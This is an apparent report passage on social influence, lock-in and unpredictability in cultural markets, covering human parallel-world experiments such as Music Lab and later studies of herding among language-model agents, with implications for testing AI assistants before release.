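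These results complicate Nagaraj and Lee's recommendation to limit dependence on any one underlying model. Doing so protects against a fault in one model, but not against a false story that reaches every model or a selling rule that all agents follow. However, Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Their opinions mostly move money between shares because Kohli built them that way. If real assistants all told their clients to leave the stock market, their opinions alone would cause market-wide selling.

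### A shared way of writing

Shared advice can also reduce variety in a population without anyone making an error. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who gradually adjust their style towards a mix of the style they prefer and the style an AI model produces.

Suppose Ann would naturally use a formal greeting in 20% of her emails and Bob in 80%, while the model uses one in 60%. Both give equal weight to their own preference and the model's style. The outcome depends on how the developer runs the model:

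- With a fixed shared model, Ann settles at 40% and Bob at 70%. The gap between them halves from 60 points to 30.
- If the developer keeps retraining the shared model on their emails, the model drifts to 50%. Ann settles at 35% and Bob at 65%, so the gap is still 30 points.
- If each has a personal model that learns half from its owner's emails and half from everyone's, Ann settles at 30% and Bob at 70%, a gap of 40 points.

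If everyone gives the model the same weight, retraining changes the common style but not how far apart people are. It also erases the model's original leaning, so the 60% doesn't affect where Ann and Bob end up. A tester who measured that leaning before release could predict the outcome well for the fixed model but poorly for the retrained one.

Thejaswi and colleagues also model how people choose a style, and suggest that they may conform more than is good for the group, because a writer gains from clear, conventional prose but ignores the value that a distinctive style has for others. The model covers style, not ideas, which may behave differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied programming competitions, where AI assistants appeared to standardise the style of code while people's approaches to the problems stayed varied. Even so, competitions with more similar entries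 had larger collective drops in score when the organisers switched to hidden test data.

### What a tester can measure

As with the vacuum cleaners, a tester can measure a shared leaning before release by sampling the model's answers and comparing them with the truth, or with the range of answers people give. Researchers already measure variety this way. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews studies that found less variety in models' outputs than in human writing or simple web searches. The most common explanation in these studies is post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds.

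The effect on society is harder to measure, since it depends on what people do with the answers. Spiro found that the three models made similar errors, then looked for signs that human forecasters had picked them up. He compared forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but he found no clear influence once he accounted for both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it does not rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. People with less expertise might defer much more.

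The share of people who use a system also matters. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 AI agents play a game in which each picks one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. A single agent running the stronger of two models had a small, uncertain advantage over the others. The advantage disappeared when two or three agents ran the stronger model, and when six ran it, they did worse than the agents running the weaker model. This was a small pilot with one pair of models, but the reason for the result is general. A good choice of side stops being good when too many players make it. Testing one stronger agent against weaker ones could not have revealed this effect.

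Kohli's simulation also suggests that a measured leaning may predict little. Across 240 simulated economies, the similarity of the agents' opinions explained only 12% of the variation in later extreme falls, and the concentration of providers explained none. An index based mainly on the agents' combined trading and its effect on prices explained 56%, but a developer can't observe that trading before release.

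### When agreement helps

Whether a shared adviser does harm depends partly on whether the error that matters is in each person's estimate or in the average. Suppose the assistant's estimate of the vacuum cleaner's life is typically off by three months, and everyone adopts it in place of their own, which was typically off by a year. Every buyer is better informed, but the average estimate is now off by three months instead of nine hours. This helps people who only want to choose a machine, but harms a manufacturer who uses the average to plan its stock of spare parts.

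A shared adviser can also draw on many independent sources. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. The firms hired the weakest staff when they all used one noisy estimate of each candidate, better staff when they used separate estimates, and the best staff when they all used the average of those separate estimates. This last arrangement is also a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan, who helped start the debate in 2021, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics believe. They are unsure whether averaging is practical, since someone still has to pay for the separate estimates.

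Contrary to a common argument, a shared hiring algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who miss out, although they may be different people. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) uses a model to show that more closely correlated rankings make the overall outcome more efficient for applicants. But if the rankings are more correlated for one group than for another, inequality between the groups may increase.

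Common conventions are useful because readers understand a standard layout more quickly and programmers can more easily maintain code in a familiar style. A single system may also be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination by one shared algorithm is easier to detect and remove than discrimination from many interacting algorithms, because the outcomes depend directly on one ranking.

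## Parallel-world experiments with people

Researchers can't restart a real market, but they can build a small one on a website, open several identical copies of it at once, and compare how the copies turn out. This is a parallel-world design. The best-known example is Music Lab, an online music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

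The experiments started from a puzzle about hits. A hit sells many times more than an average song or book, which suggests that hits are far better than the rest and that experts should be able to recognise them. Yet eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, as Salganik and Watts (2009) point out in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. Social influence could explain both facts. If people follow one another, small early differences in popularity can grow into huge ones, and nobody can tell in advance which song will become a hit.

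### Eight histories of one music market

Salganik and colleagues recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them free music. Each visitor saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands and could play as many as they liked. Visitors had to rate each song they played from one to five stars, and could then download it. A song's market share is its share of all downloads in its world.

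The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to the independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate worlds in the influence condition, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads, and nobody knew that other worlds existed.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different people:

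- In the first experiment, the menu was a grid of 16 rows and three columns, in a random order for each visitor.
- In the second, the menu was a single column. In the influence worlds, the most downloaded song was at the top. In the independent world, the order was random.

Each influence world had about 700 people and each independent world about 1,400.

The songs had to be unfamiliar so that their popularity outside the experiment wouldn't affect participants' choices. A student-radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognised none of the bands. A survey of the participants was less useful, because about 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up. The figures for obscure real bands were similar.

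### Calculating the unpredictability score

The unpredictability score, U, starts with one song. Suppose a song gets 2% of the downloads in one world, 5% in a second and 11% in a third. The three pairs of worlds differ by 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, so the song's own score is their average, 6 points. In general, the score of song i is

uᵢ = Σ |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| ÷ (W(W − 1)/2),

where mᵢⱼ is the song's market share in world j, W is the number of worlds, and the sum covers every pair of worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. U is the average of these scores over all S songs:

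U = Σ uᵢ ÷ S.

If a second song gets 3%, 4% and 5% in the same three worlds, its score is 1.3 points, and the average for the two songs is 3.7.

The size of U depends on the number of options. With 48 songs, the average market share is about 2%, so a U of one percentage point is about half the average song's share. In a market with two products, the same U would hardly matter. Comparing Music Lab's U with the 33 points of the two-colour urn would therefore be misleading.

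U is also above zero when people don't influence each other. If all 48 songs were equally popular and everyone chose alone, two worlds of this size would still differ by about 0.6 percentage points per song, because different people happened to visit each world. The researchers had to find out how much of U came from this kind of chance.

For that, they needed at least two independent worlds, but they had only one, with twice as many people as each influence world. So they randomly split its 1,400 visitors into two halves and compared the songs' market shares between them, repeating this 1,000 times and averaging the results. A random half can serve as a separate world because people in the independent condition don't affect one another. The halves had to be as big as the influence worlds because smaller groups differ more by chance.

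### Which songs became hits

People paid attention to the download counts. According to Salganik and Watts, visitors to the influence worlds of the first experiment had about a 20% chance of playing the most downloaded song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the second experiment, which showed the songs in a ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

Success became more unequal as a result. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, the average difference in market share between two randomly chosen songs, scaled from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (maximum inequality). In the first experiment it was 0.24 in the independent world and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the influence worlds. In the second, the corresponding figures were 0.19 and between 0.45 and 0.56. Every world with a ranked list was more unequal than any world with a random grid.

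Success also became less predictable. In both experiments, U was higher in the influence condition than in the split independent world, by more than luck would easily explain. The ranked list raised U by about 50% compared with the grid, but this difference is less certain because its p-value was about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 28 pairs all come from the same eight worlds, so they are weaker evidence than 28 independent pairs would be, and their number doesn't settle how many worlds a test needs.

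Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. In the influence worlds, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market share varied most between worlds for the best songs, while rank varied most for songs of middling quality. A record company could therefore have safely rejected the worst songs but not predicted which song would become the biggest hit.

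The counts seem to have worked mainly by directing people's attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data, separating the decision to play a song from the decision to download it, and found that social influence affected only the first. In both experiments, at least half of the visitors played no more than one song, so a good song that nobody had noticed had little chance of gaining downloads through its quality.

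It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two experiments came from the counts. The second experiment displayed them more prominently, but it also put popular songs at the top, where people would probably have played them more often anyway. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments that tried to separate the effect of social influence from that of ranking. Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking increased unpredictability more than social influence did. Another study, run in a supervised computer lab, found no evidence that social influence had an effect.

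A site's designers may have a lot of control over how unpredictable its market is. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that unpredictability depends on how a market uses social influence. It also argues that social influence always makes the market more efficient if the site orders its songs to maximise the chance of a download at each step.

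### What tests on individuals would have predicted

Salganik and Watts also calculated how well a company could have forecast the market from tests on people who chose alone. They added up the errors in the predicted market shares of all 48 songs, a total that can range from 0 to 2. In the second experiment, a forecaster who knew nothing and gave every song an equal share would have had an error of 0.77. A forecaster who knew each song's exact share in the independent condition would have had an error of 0.65, only 16% lower.

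This is close to what an AI developer does when it tests a system on users one at a time. But part of the other 84% of the error was avoidable, because the forecast copied the independent shares even though popular songs tend to pull further ahead once people can see the counts. A forecaster who allowed for this tendency would have done better. The rest of the error was inherent, because no single forecast can be right for eight different worlds.

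In contrast, a song's average rank across many worlds was quite easy to predict. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight influence worlds, the averages from the first and second experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Good songs did better on the whole, but the researchers could see this only because they had several worlds to average, whereas a real market has one.

### False popularity and a new audience

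In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts used the same website, with 12,207 participants, to test whether falsely showing a song as popular can make it popular. Partway through, in two worlds, they swapped the popularity count and list position of the most popular song with those of the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so the popularity ranking did not stay fully inverted. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. The drop in downloads is easy to miss in a test of individual users, because each visitor saw a normal menu and downloaded whatever they liked.

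Most of the original participants were young Americans, who may be unusually quick to follow a crowd. So for their 2009 study, Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated study. The new participants were older, more male and more international than the first group. They played twice as many songs and liked them less. Song popularity in the two experiments' independent conditions had a correlation of only 0.37.

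The repetition had one independent world and two influence worlds. Success was again more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts. The influence worlds seemed to differ less from each other than in the earlier ranked-list experiment, perhaps because people who play more songs are less likely to miss a good one. But two influence worlds give only one pair to compare, so this estimate of U is rough.

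The two audiences often favoured different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, ranked in the bottom half in six of the eight influence worlds with the younger audience, but fifth and sixth in the two worlds with the older one. Using market shares from one of the new influence worlds to forecast those in an old one gave only 2% less error than assuming every song had an equal share. Forecasting in the other direction gave 3% more error than that assumption. Testing songs on individuals from the audience being forecast cut the error by 38% in the new experiment.

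Salganik and Watts call these forecasting results purely suggestive. If they hold more widely, a successful launch in one country would be weak evidence about how a launch would go in another, since both the people and the luck would be different.

### Political parties that swapped sides

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested whether political disagreements, like tastes in pop songs, could depend on luck. They recruited 4,581 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, for two experiments. Each experiment had ten worlds, two independent and eight with social influence.

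Participants read up to 20 statements, on subjects such as cryptocurrencies and robot lawyers, and said whether they agreed. The researchers had pretested the statements to find ones on which the parties had few settled views. In the influence worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if both had been equally likely to agree. Each answer updated the comparison for the next person in that world.

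In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any statement in the independent worlds. The average gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement rose from about 10 percentage points to between 20 and 30 under social influence.

Macy and colleagues found that which party ended up on which side was largely a matter of luck. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. For example, Democrats backed a statement about students' character in one world and Republicans opposed it, but in four other worlds their positions were reversed. For a randomly chosen issue and pair of influence worlds, the parties had swapped sides 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

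A pollster in any one of these worlds would have found clear party divisions and could have attributed them to ideology. A second poll in the same world would have shown the same divisions, so the pollster would have had no reason to doubt that explanation without comparing results from another world.

In the influence worlds, the first few answers to a question predicted how the parties would later differ on it better than people's independent opinions did. Macy and colleagues measured the difference between the parties among the first ten people to answer each question, and compared it with the difference among everyone who followed. The correlation was 0.67. The difference between the parties among the 463 people who answered independently had a correlation of only 0.18 with the difference in the influence worlds. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that each accounts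 for, about 45% and 3%.

Those ten people may not have caused everything that followed, because all but the very first could already see which party was ahead and so were themselves part of the cascade. Still, the result suggests that a process can be unpredictable before it starts and fairly predictable soon afterwards. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, reached a similar conclusion about Music Lab. They derived a rule for identifying the eventual winner early on, which had considerable though imperfect success, including on similar data that they had not used to derive it.

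The second experiment by Macy and colleagues had the same statements, colours and number of worlds, but presented the task to its 2,310 participants as a game. Before giving their own opinion, people in the influence worlds had to choose an explanation for their party's position and then predict which party would be more likely to agree. They could win $100 for accurate predictions. The researchers expected the game to strengthen social influence, but the game weakened it. In 38% of their predictions, people went against the pattern that earlier participants had set, perhaps because choosing an explanation made them think about what the statement meant.

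The parties still swapped sides on some issues, but independent opinion now predicted the outcome better than the first ten people did, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.42. With two extra questions, the process went from depending mainly on luck to depending mainly on what people thought. A developer who measures unpredictability with one version of an assistant's interface cannot safely assume that the next version will be equally unpredictable.

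### Popularity drifting back towards quality

The main challenge to these findings is that the experiments may have stopped too early. van de Rijt, whose test for lock-in compares an option's current share with its share of the next choices, applied it to six earlier studies. In each one, social information favoured an option that was no better than the alternative, and often worse. Some of his comparisons were:

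| Task | Share of earlier choices for the favoured option | Share of new choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of lines, when everyone before was wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same task, when one earlier answer was right | 88% | 9% |
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same task, with a smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing petitions | 99% | 52% |
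| Funding projects that had four early donations or one | 80% | 66% |

In every row, people favoured the leading option less than the people before them had appeared to. The next group would therefore see a smaller lead and follow it less, which is self-correction. In the line-judging task, only 37% of people repeated the majority's wrong answer, so it could not remain the majority answer for long. Psychologists nevertheless often cite this task, from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, to show how readily people conform.

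He found the same drift in Music Lab. He split the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half and correlated the songs' ranks in each half with their ranks in the independent condition. The correlation was higher for the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, which showed the songs in a random grid, it rose from 0.63 to 0.78 on average, almost matching the 0.79 from a similar number of independent downloads. In the second experiment, which used a ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the independent benchmark of 0.75.

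He suggests that the first visitors had no guidance, played a few of the 48 songs and missed most of the best ones. Later visitors could follow the counts, which tended to lead them to better songs. In this account, social influence slowly helped people find what they liked, unlike in the cascade model, where people stop learning from one another.

He also re-examined the upside-down counts. The swap had favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground in both worlds. Among later visitors, the original best song, which the researchers had put at the bottom of a long list, beat its rival by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. This is compatible with Salganik and Watts's finding that false popularity often became real, because a lead can shrink throughout an experiment without disappearing before the end.

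Since none of these studies had run until popularity settled, van de Rijt ran a longer one, with 5,068 online participants and seven questions. Each question had two options, such as two pieces of music or two fictional election candidates. Between 31% and 41% of the people who chose independently picked the less popular option. In the main influence condition, he gave that option a false lead of about 93% to 7%.

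The first 100 participants chose the inferior option about half the time, and the next 100 somewhat less often. By the end, the better option had won on all seven questions. The false lead had almost no lasting effect. On the election question, for example, 42.6% of people chose the inferior candidate in the influence condition, compared with 39.6% in the independent one. Lock-in did occur on two questions when participants could see only the options that two earlier people had chosen (see the earlier section on models).

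Van de Rijt points out that these results don't contradict the finding that U was higher under social influence. Suppose the same song comes first in two worlds, but with 20% of the downloads in one and 8% in the other. The song contributes a difference of 12 points to U, although its rank is the same. He argues that, in the long run, popularity tends to follow the order of quality but can exaggerate the gaps in quality. The order may matter most to listeners, but the difference between 20% and 8% matters a great deal to a band trying to earn a living or a factory deciding how much to produce.

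### When a narrow lead is enough

Macy and colleagues checked their own experiments for this drift and found none. The worlds were no more alike in the last third of the responses than in the first. The researchers think this is because of what people could see. Music Lab displayed exact counts, so every download of an unpopular song made it look slightly more popular to the next visitor. Macy's participants saw only which party was ahead. If a few people went against their party, what the next person saw usually didn't change, so the pressure on them didn't either.

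In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues (2024) turned this explanation into a general condition for lock-in. The marginal majority effect, M, is how much more likely people are to choose an option when it is just ahead than when it is just behind. The preference gap, d, is how much more often people choose the better option when the two are tied. If M is greater than d, the inferior option can lock in.

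Suppose that 45% of people choose option A when A and B are tied, and 55% choose B, so d is 10 percentage points. What happens after A takes an early lead depends on how strongly people lean towards the leader:

- If they lean by 10 points, 55% of them choose A when it is ahead and 35% when it is behind, so M is 20 points. Once A has a solid lead, it can keep about 55% of the market indefinitely, although most people would have chosen B.
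- If they lean by only 3 points, M is 6 points. Even when A is ahead, just 48% of people choose it, so its share falls below half and it loses the lead.

In the first case, the market locks in with only a small majority for one option. In older models, such as Arthur's model of competing technologies, one option ends up taking the whole market, so someone who knows only those models might see a 55–45 split and assume the market was still open.

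The same condition explains the threshold for the assistant that recommends whichever of two products has more reviews. If a fraction w of buyers follow its advice, a product gains w when it moves into the lead, so M = w. In that example, 85% of the other buyers chose the better product and 15% chose the inferior one. When the products are tied, the assistant's followers split evenly, so d = 0.7(1 − w). M exceeds d when w is above about 41%, the lock-in threshold calculated earlier.

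Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested their condition on 57 questions. Seven came from van de Rijt's experiment, 20 from the first experiment by Macy and colleagues, and 30 from a quiz that Frey and van de Rijt ran in 2021 with 10 or 15 worlds of 100 people per question. M was greater than d on 28 of the questions, and on 27 of these the inferior option finished ahead in at least one world. This happened on only five of the other 29 questions.

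The fit is impressive but calls for caution. The researchers used the same data to estimate M and to look for lock-in, although a check with separate data gave similar results. Many of the 28 questions also come from Macy's experiment, where the display made a narrow lead as influential as a wide one. Finally, it counted as lock-in if the inferior option was ahead when the experiment ended, and some of those leads might have disappeared with a few hundred more participants.

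The condition helps to explain why two careful experiments pointed in opposite directions. Macy and colleagues chose statements on which the parties hardly differed, so modest influence could tip them either way. van de Rijt's pairs had no obvious favourite, but the better option still led by about 19 to 38 percentage points when people chose independently. On most of his questions, people did lean towards the option that was ahead, but not enough to overcome such large gaps.

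Path dependence is therefore most likely when the options are about equally good, in which case people who end up with the inferior one lose little. The outcome may still matter for other reasons, such as a whole population now depending on one supplier. Lock-in to a much worse option requires much stronger influence. Hiding the alternatives can have that effect, but showing a popularity count rarely does.

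### How long a lead has to last

A process that eventually corrects itself may do so too slowly to help. The halfway rule in the earlier section always led back to the better option, but it took over 300 groups of people to get close. Van de Rijt acknowledges that popularity can fail to match quality for a long time, and that people who manipulate social information could profit in the meantime. If an AI assistant gives one candidate a lucky lead a month before an election, a correction the following year would come too late to affect the result.

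A short experiment can therefore overstate the eventual effect of accidents, even if it fairly measures their effect over a few weeks. It can also understate the eventual effect if it ends before lock-in begins, as a trial with 1,000 users nearly always would in the slower version of Arthur's model.

The dispute over Music Lab partly reflects this ambiguity. Salganik and colleagues found that unpredictability (U) had become fairly stable by the end of each experiment and concluded that more participants would probably not have changed it much. But the rankings of new downloads were still moving towards quality. Total downloads respond slowly to new ones because they include all the early ones. To see where a process is heading, researchers should therefore look at recent choices as well as the running total.

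### From songs to an AI assistant

These experiments show that inherent unpredictability exists and that researchers can measure it. Outcomes differed between identical populations with identical options by more than independent choice would explain. But no participants used an AI system, so the experiments can't provide an estimate of U for one.

In these experiments, people influenced one another through a simple, accurate signal, such as a download count or a coloured line of text. Everyone who saw the signal at a given moment saw the same thing. An AI assistant may give different users different answers, and its answers may change when its developer retrains it. It may also weaken the influence of earlier buyers by assessing quality independently of their choices.

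The artificial setting could have made influence weaker or stronger than in ordinary life. Music Lab had no advertising, no radio and no friends recommending songs, and Salganik and colleagues expected real social influence to be far stronger. They also excluded data from people who might have heard about particular songs elsewhere. Any such people they missed would have made the influence worlds more alike, so the true U may be somewhat higher. But the songs and political statements were chosen to be unfamiliar, and people presumably rely more on others when they have no opinion yet. They might be much harder to sway about a medicine they already take or a party they have always voted for.

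The worlds were also tiny compared with the user base of a large AI assistant. Macy's worlds had about 230 people each, and Music Lab's had about 700. Differences between worlds may shrink as the population grows, as with the coin tosses described earlier, or persist, as in the Pólya urn. A developer could check which happens with an assistant by running worlds of several sizes. According to Gelastopoulos and colleagues, the quiz by Frey and van de Rijt used two sizes, but only 15 and 100 people.

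Cost need not prevent a developer from running such an experiment. Salganik and Watts estimated in 2009 that paying $8 to each of the 17,271 participants in the first two experiments and the repetition would have cost about $138,000. At that rate, one Music Lab experiment, with eight influence worlds and an independent one, would cost about $57,000. The developer could replace the download counts with an AI assistant that learns from earlier visitors and leave the rest of the design almost unchanged. The developer could also replace the visitors with language-model agents that choose the songs, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) does in repeating the experiment.

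## Parallel worlds of AI agents, alone and with people

With language-model agents instead of people, a researcher can create a new world by running a program again. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji, Chen and Macy repeated Music Lab in 221 worlds with 168,480 agents. Macy had earlier led the experiments in which Democrats and Republicans swapped sides.

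### Music Lab with 13 language models

Each agent was a language model with a short persona: an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. The agent saw the titles of 48 songs and picked four. It then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one to others. The researchers had generated the songs with the program Suno so that the songs, and opinions about them, were unlikely to be in any model's training data.

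Each of the 13 models had its own 17 worlds, set up much like Music Lab's. One independent world had 1,440 agents, and the other 16 had 720 each. In eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. In the eight strong-influence worlds, they also saw these counts, but the most recommended songs were at the top.

Each world ran on a single model, and its agents acted one after another without talking to each other. A world therefore resembles one AI assistant that serves 720 users in turn and can look up what it recommended to earlier users.

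The researchers first measured how far the songs' market shares in each influence world moved from those in the independent world. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share in the influence world and qᵢ its share in the independent world. D is zero if the shares are the same. It is large when a world gives many recommendations to songs that few agents chose independently.

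Every model moved away from its independent choices in both influence conditions. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as Music Lab's human participants under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence. The models varied a lot. With a ranked list, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

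The worlds also moved towards different songs, which made the result less predictable. Under strong influence, the unpredictability score, U, averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 in the independent condition. With 48 songs, a U of 2.4 points means that 57% of the recommendations in one world would have to go to different songs to match another world. The equivalent figure for the independent condition is 7%.

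That 57% is an average across all 13 models, with about 37% for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and 70% for the other eight. When the counts appeared beside a randomly ordered list, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. With a ranked list, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people.

### What the first 30 agents predicted

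The researchers also compared two ways of forecasting a song's market share: its share in the independent world, and its share among the first 30 agents in the same influence world. These are some of the correlations under strong influence:

| Population | With the independent world | First 30 with later agents |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
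| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Independent choices accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in market share for GPT-5, but only about 1% for Gemma 3 4B (the squares of the values in the first column). A developer testing agents one at a time could therefore have learned much more about market share with GPT-5 than with Gemma 3 4B.

Early agents tend to pick songs that appeal to most agents, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents doesn't prove that luck decided the result. Broad appeal probably explains much of GPT-5's result, since both of its correlations are high. With Gemma 3 4B, the later agents mostly repeated whatever ranking the first 30 happened to produce.

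Under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 people in each Music Lab world had a correlation of only 0.32 with later choices, compared with 0.74 for independent choices. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices still predicted later choices better than independent choices did.

### Capability and self-correction

Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, were less prone to herding. Across the 13 models, the score correlated at −0.85 with divergence under strong influence and at about −0.7 with unpredictability relative to the model's own baseline. The models differ in many other ways, so capability may not be the cause. But the strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these 13 and may well herd less on a task like this.

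Hashemi and colleagues also expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but warn that harder tasks, discussion between agents or rewards for conformity could increase it again. Ross and colleagues found in their trading experiment that more capable models agree more with one another. Greater capability might therefore make outcomes depend less on luck but make shared errors more common.

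Less herding did not reliably lead to self-correction, which had occurred in 15 of Music Lab's 16 influence worlds. In the agents' worlds, popularity sometimes moved towards independent choices and sometimes away from them, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The researchers note that a longer run might still have produced correction.

The two stages of the task, choosing a song and then judging it, may explain this difference. Krumme and colleagues found that the counts in Music Lab affected only which songs people played. A popular but mediocre song could therefore lose ground once people had heard it. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that agents were more likely to pick popular songs and also judged them more favourably after reading the lyrics, which would make such a song less likely to lose ground.

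### Changing the settings

The results did not depend much on how randomly the models chose their words, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely next word, and higher values allow more variety. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight non-reasoning models changed U only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.1 points.

Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence by more than a third, but U fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 points. An assistant that considers more options before answering would probably stay closer to its independent judgement, but its recommendations could still depend heavily on early accidents.

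As in Music Lab, the ranked list makes it hard to tell whether the agents responded to the counts or just to the top of the page. In the independent worlds, most models picked songs almost evenly from all positions, whereas people strongly favoured the top of the list. The agents were therefore probably responding to the counts. Some of the human herding under strong influence may have come from position alone, in which case the comparison with people understates how much more the agents responded to popularity.

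The comparison with people is loose, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. The agents read lyrics instead of listening to recordings, judged a fixed number of songs, and recommended songs to others instead of downloading them for themselves. The last difference could matter a lot, because someone choosing for strangers may reasonably treat a song's popularity as evidence of what they like, while someone choosing for themselves can ignore it. The researchers therefore use the human figures only as a rough benchmark and call for an experiment in which people do the agents' task. Comparisons between the models don't have this problem, because all 13 did the same task with the same songs.

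### Forecasting a cascade from single answers

Even when luck plays a large part, a developer may be able to calculate the odds in advance. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* for agents that decide whether to share a political post on a social network.

Each network had 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared it, the agent learned how many had done so and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined decided again when another contact shared the post, with no memory of its earlier decisions.

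The researchers separately measured f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have. They put each combination to the model 200 times, which took about two million requests per post. An agent with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

For example, if the chance is 20% with one sharing contact, 30% with two and 50% with three, the probability that an agent with three sharing contacts has shared is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 72%.

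Finally, the researchers looked for a level of sharing that sustains itself. Let q be the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared. From q and F, they calculated how likely each agent is to share, which gives a new value of q. They started with q at zero and repeated the calculation until q stopped changing. This is the same idea as finding where f(p) equals p in the earlier models.

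As a simplified example, suppose every agent has three contacts and receives the post from one of them, which leaves two who might share it next. For a post about the right to own a gun, an agent with one sharing contact out of three had a measured 82% chance of sharing it. Each sharer would then lead to an average of 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 new sharers, so the post could spread from a few agents. For the other three posts, the chance was at most 23%. Each sharer would lead to fewer than half a new sharer on average, so the post would soon die out unless many agents shared it at the start.

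The forecasts closely matched the average results of the full simulations on three kinds of network. They also gave roughly the right number of initial sharers for a post to reach half of the agents. This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can forecast some collective outcomes before release. The match is less surprising given that the agents saw only the post and two numbers, and the researchers had measured the model's response to both.

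### How a forecast goes wrong

The forecasts failed when the researchers left out how many contacts an agent had. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent almost never shared it. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

Baumann and Starnini also made forecasts from the fraction alone, using the average response of agents with different numbers of contacts. On a network where a few agents had very many contacts, these forecasts were wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Setting off a huge cascade took between 4% and 13% of the agents as initial sharers, but the forecasts predicted that a handful would be enough.

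Part of this error came from a crude average that counted each number of contacts once, regardless of how many agents had that number. As a result, the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts had 94% of the weight. Weighting the agents more sensibly still left errors of at least about three points for every post and network.

No standard correction would have fixed the forecasts, because the error had the opposite sign for the gun post on a sparse network. There, the average response missed a large cascade and underestimated its reach by up to 50 points. An ordinary benchmark question contains nothing about what other users have done, so it would leave out even more of the context.

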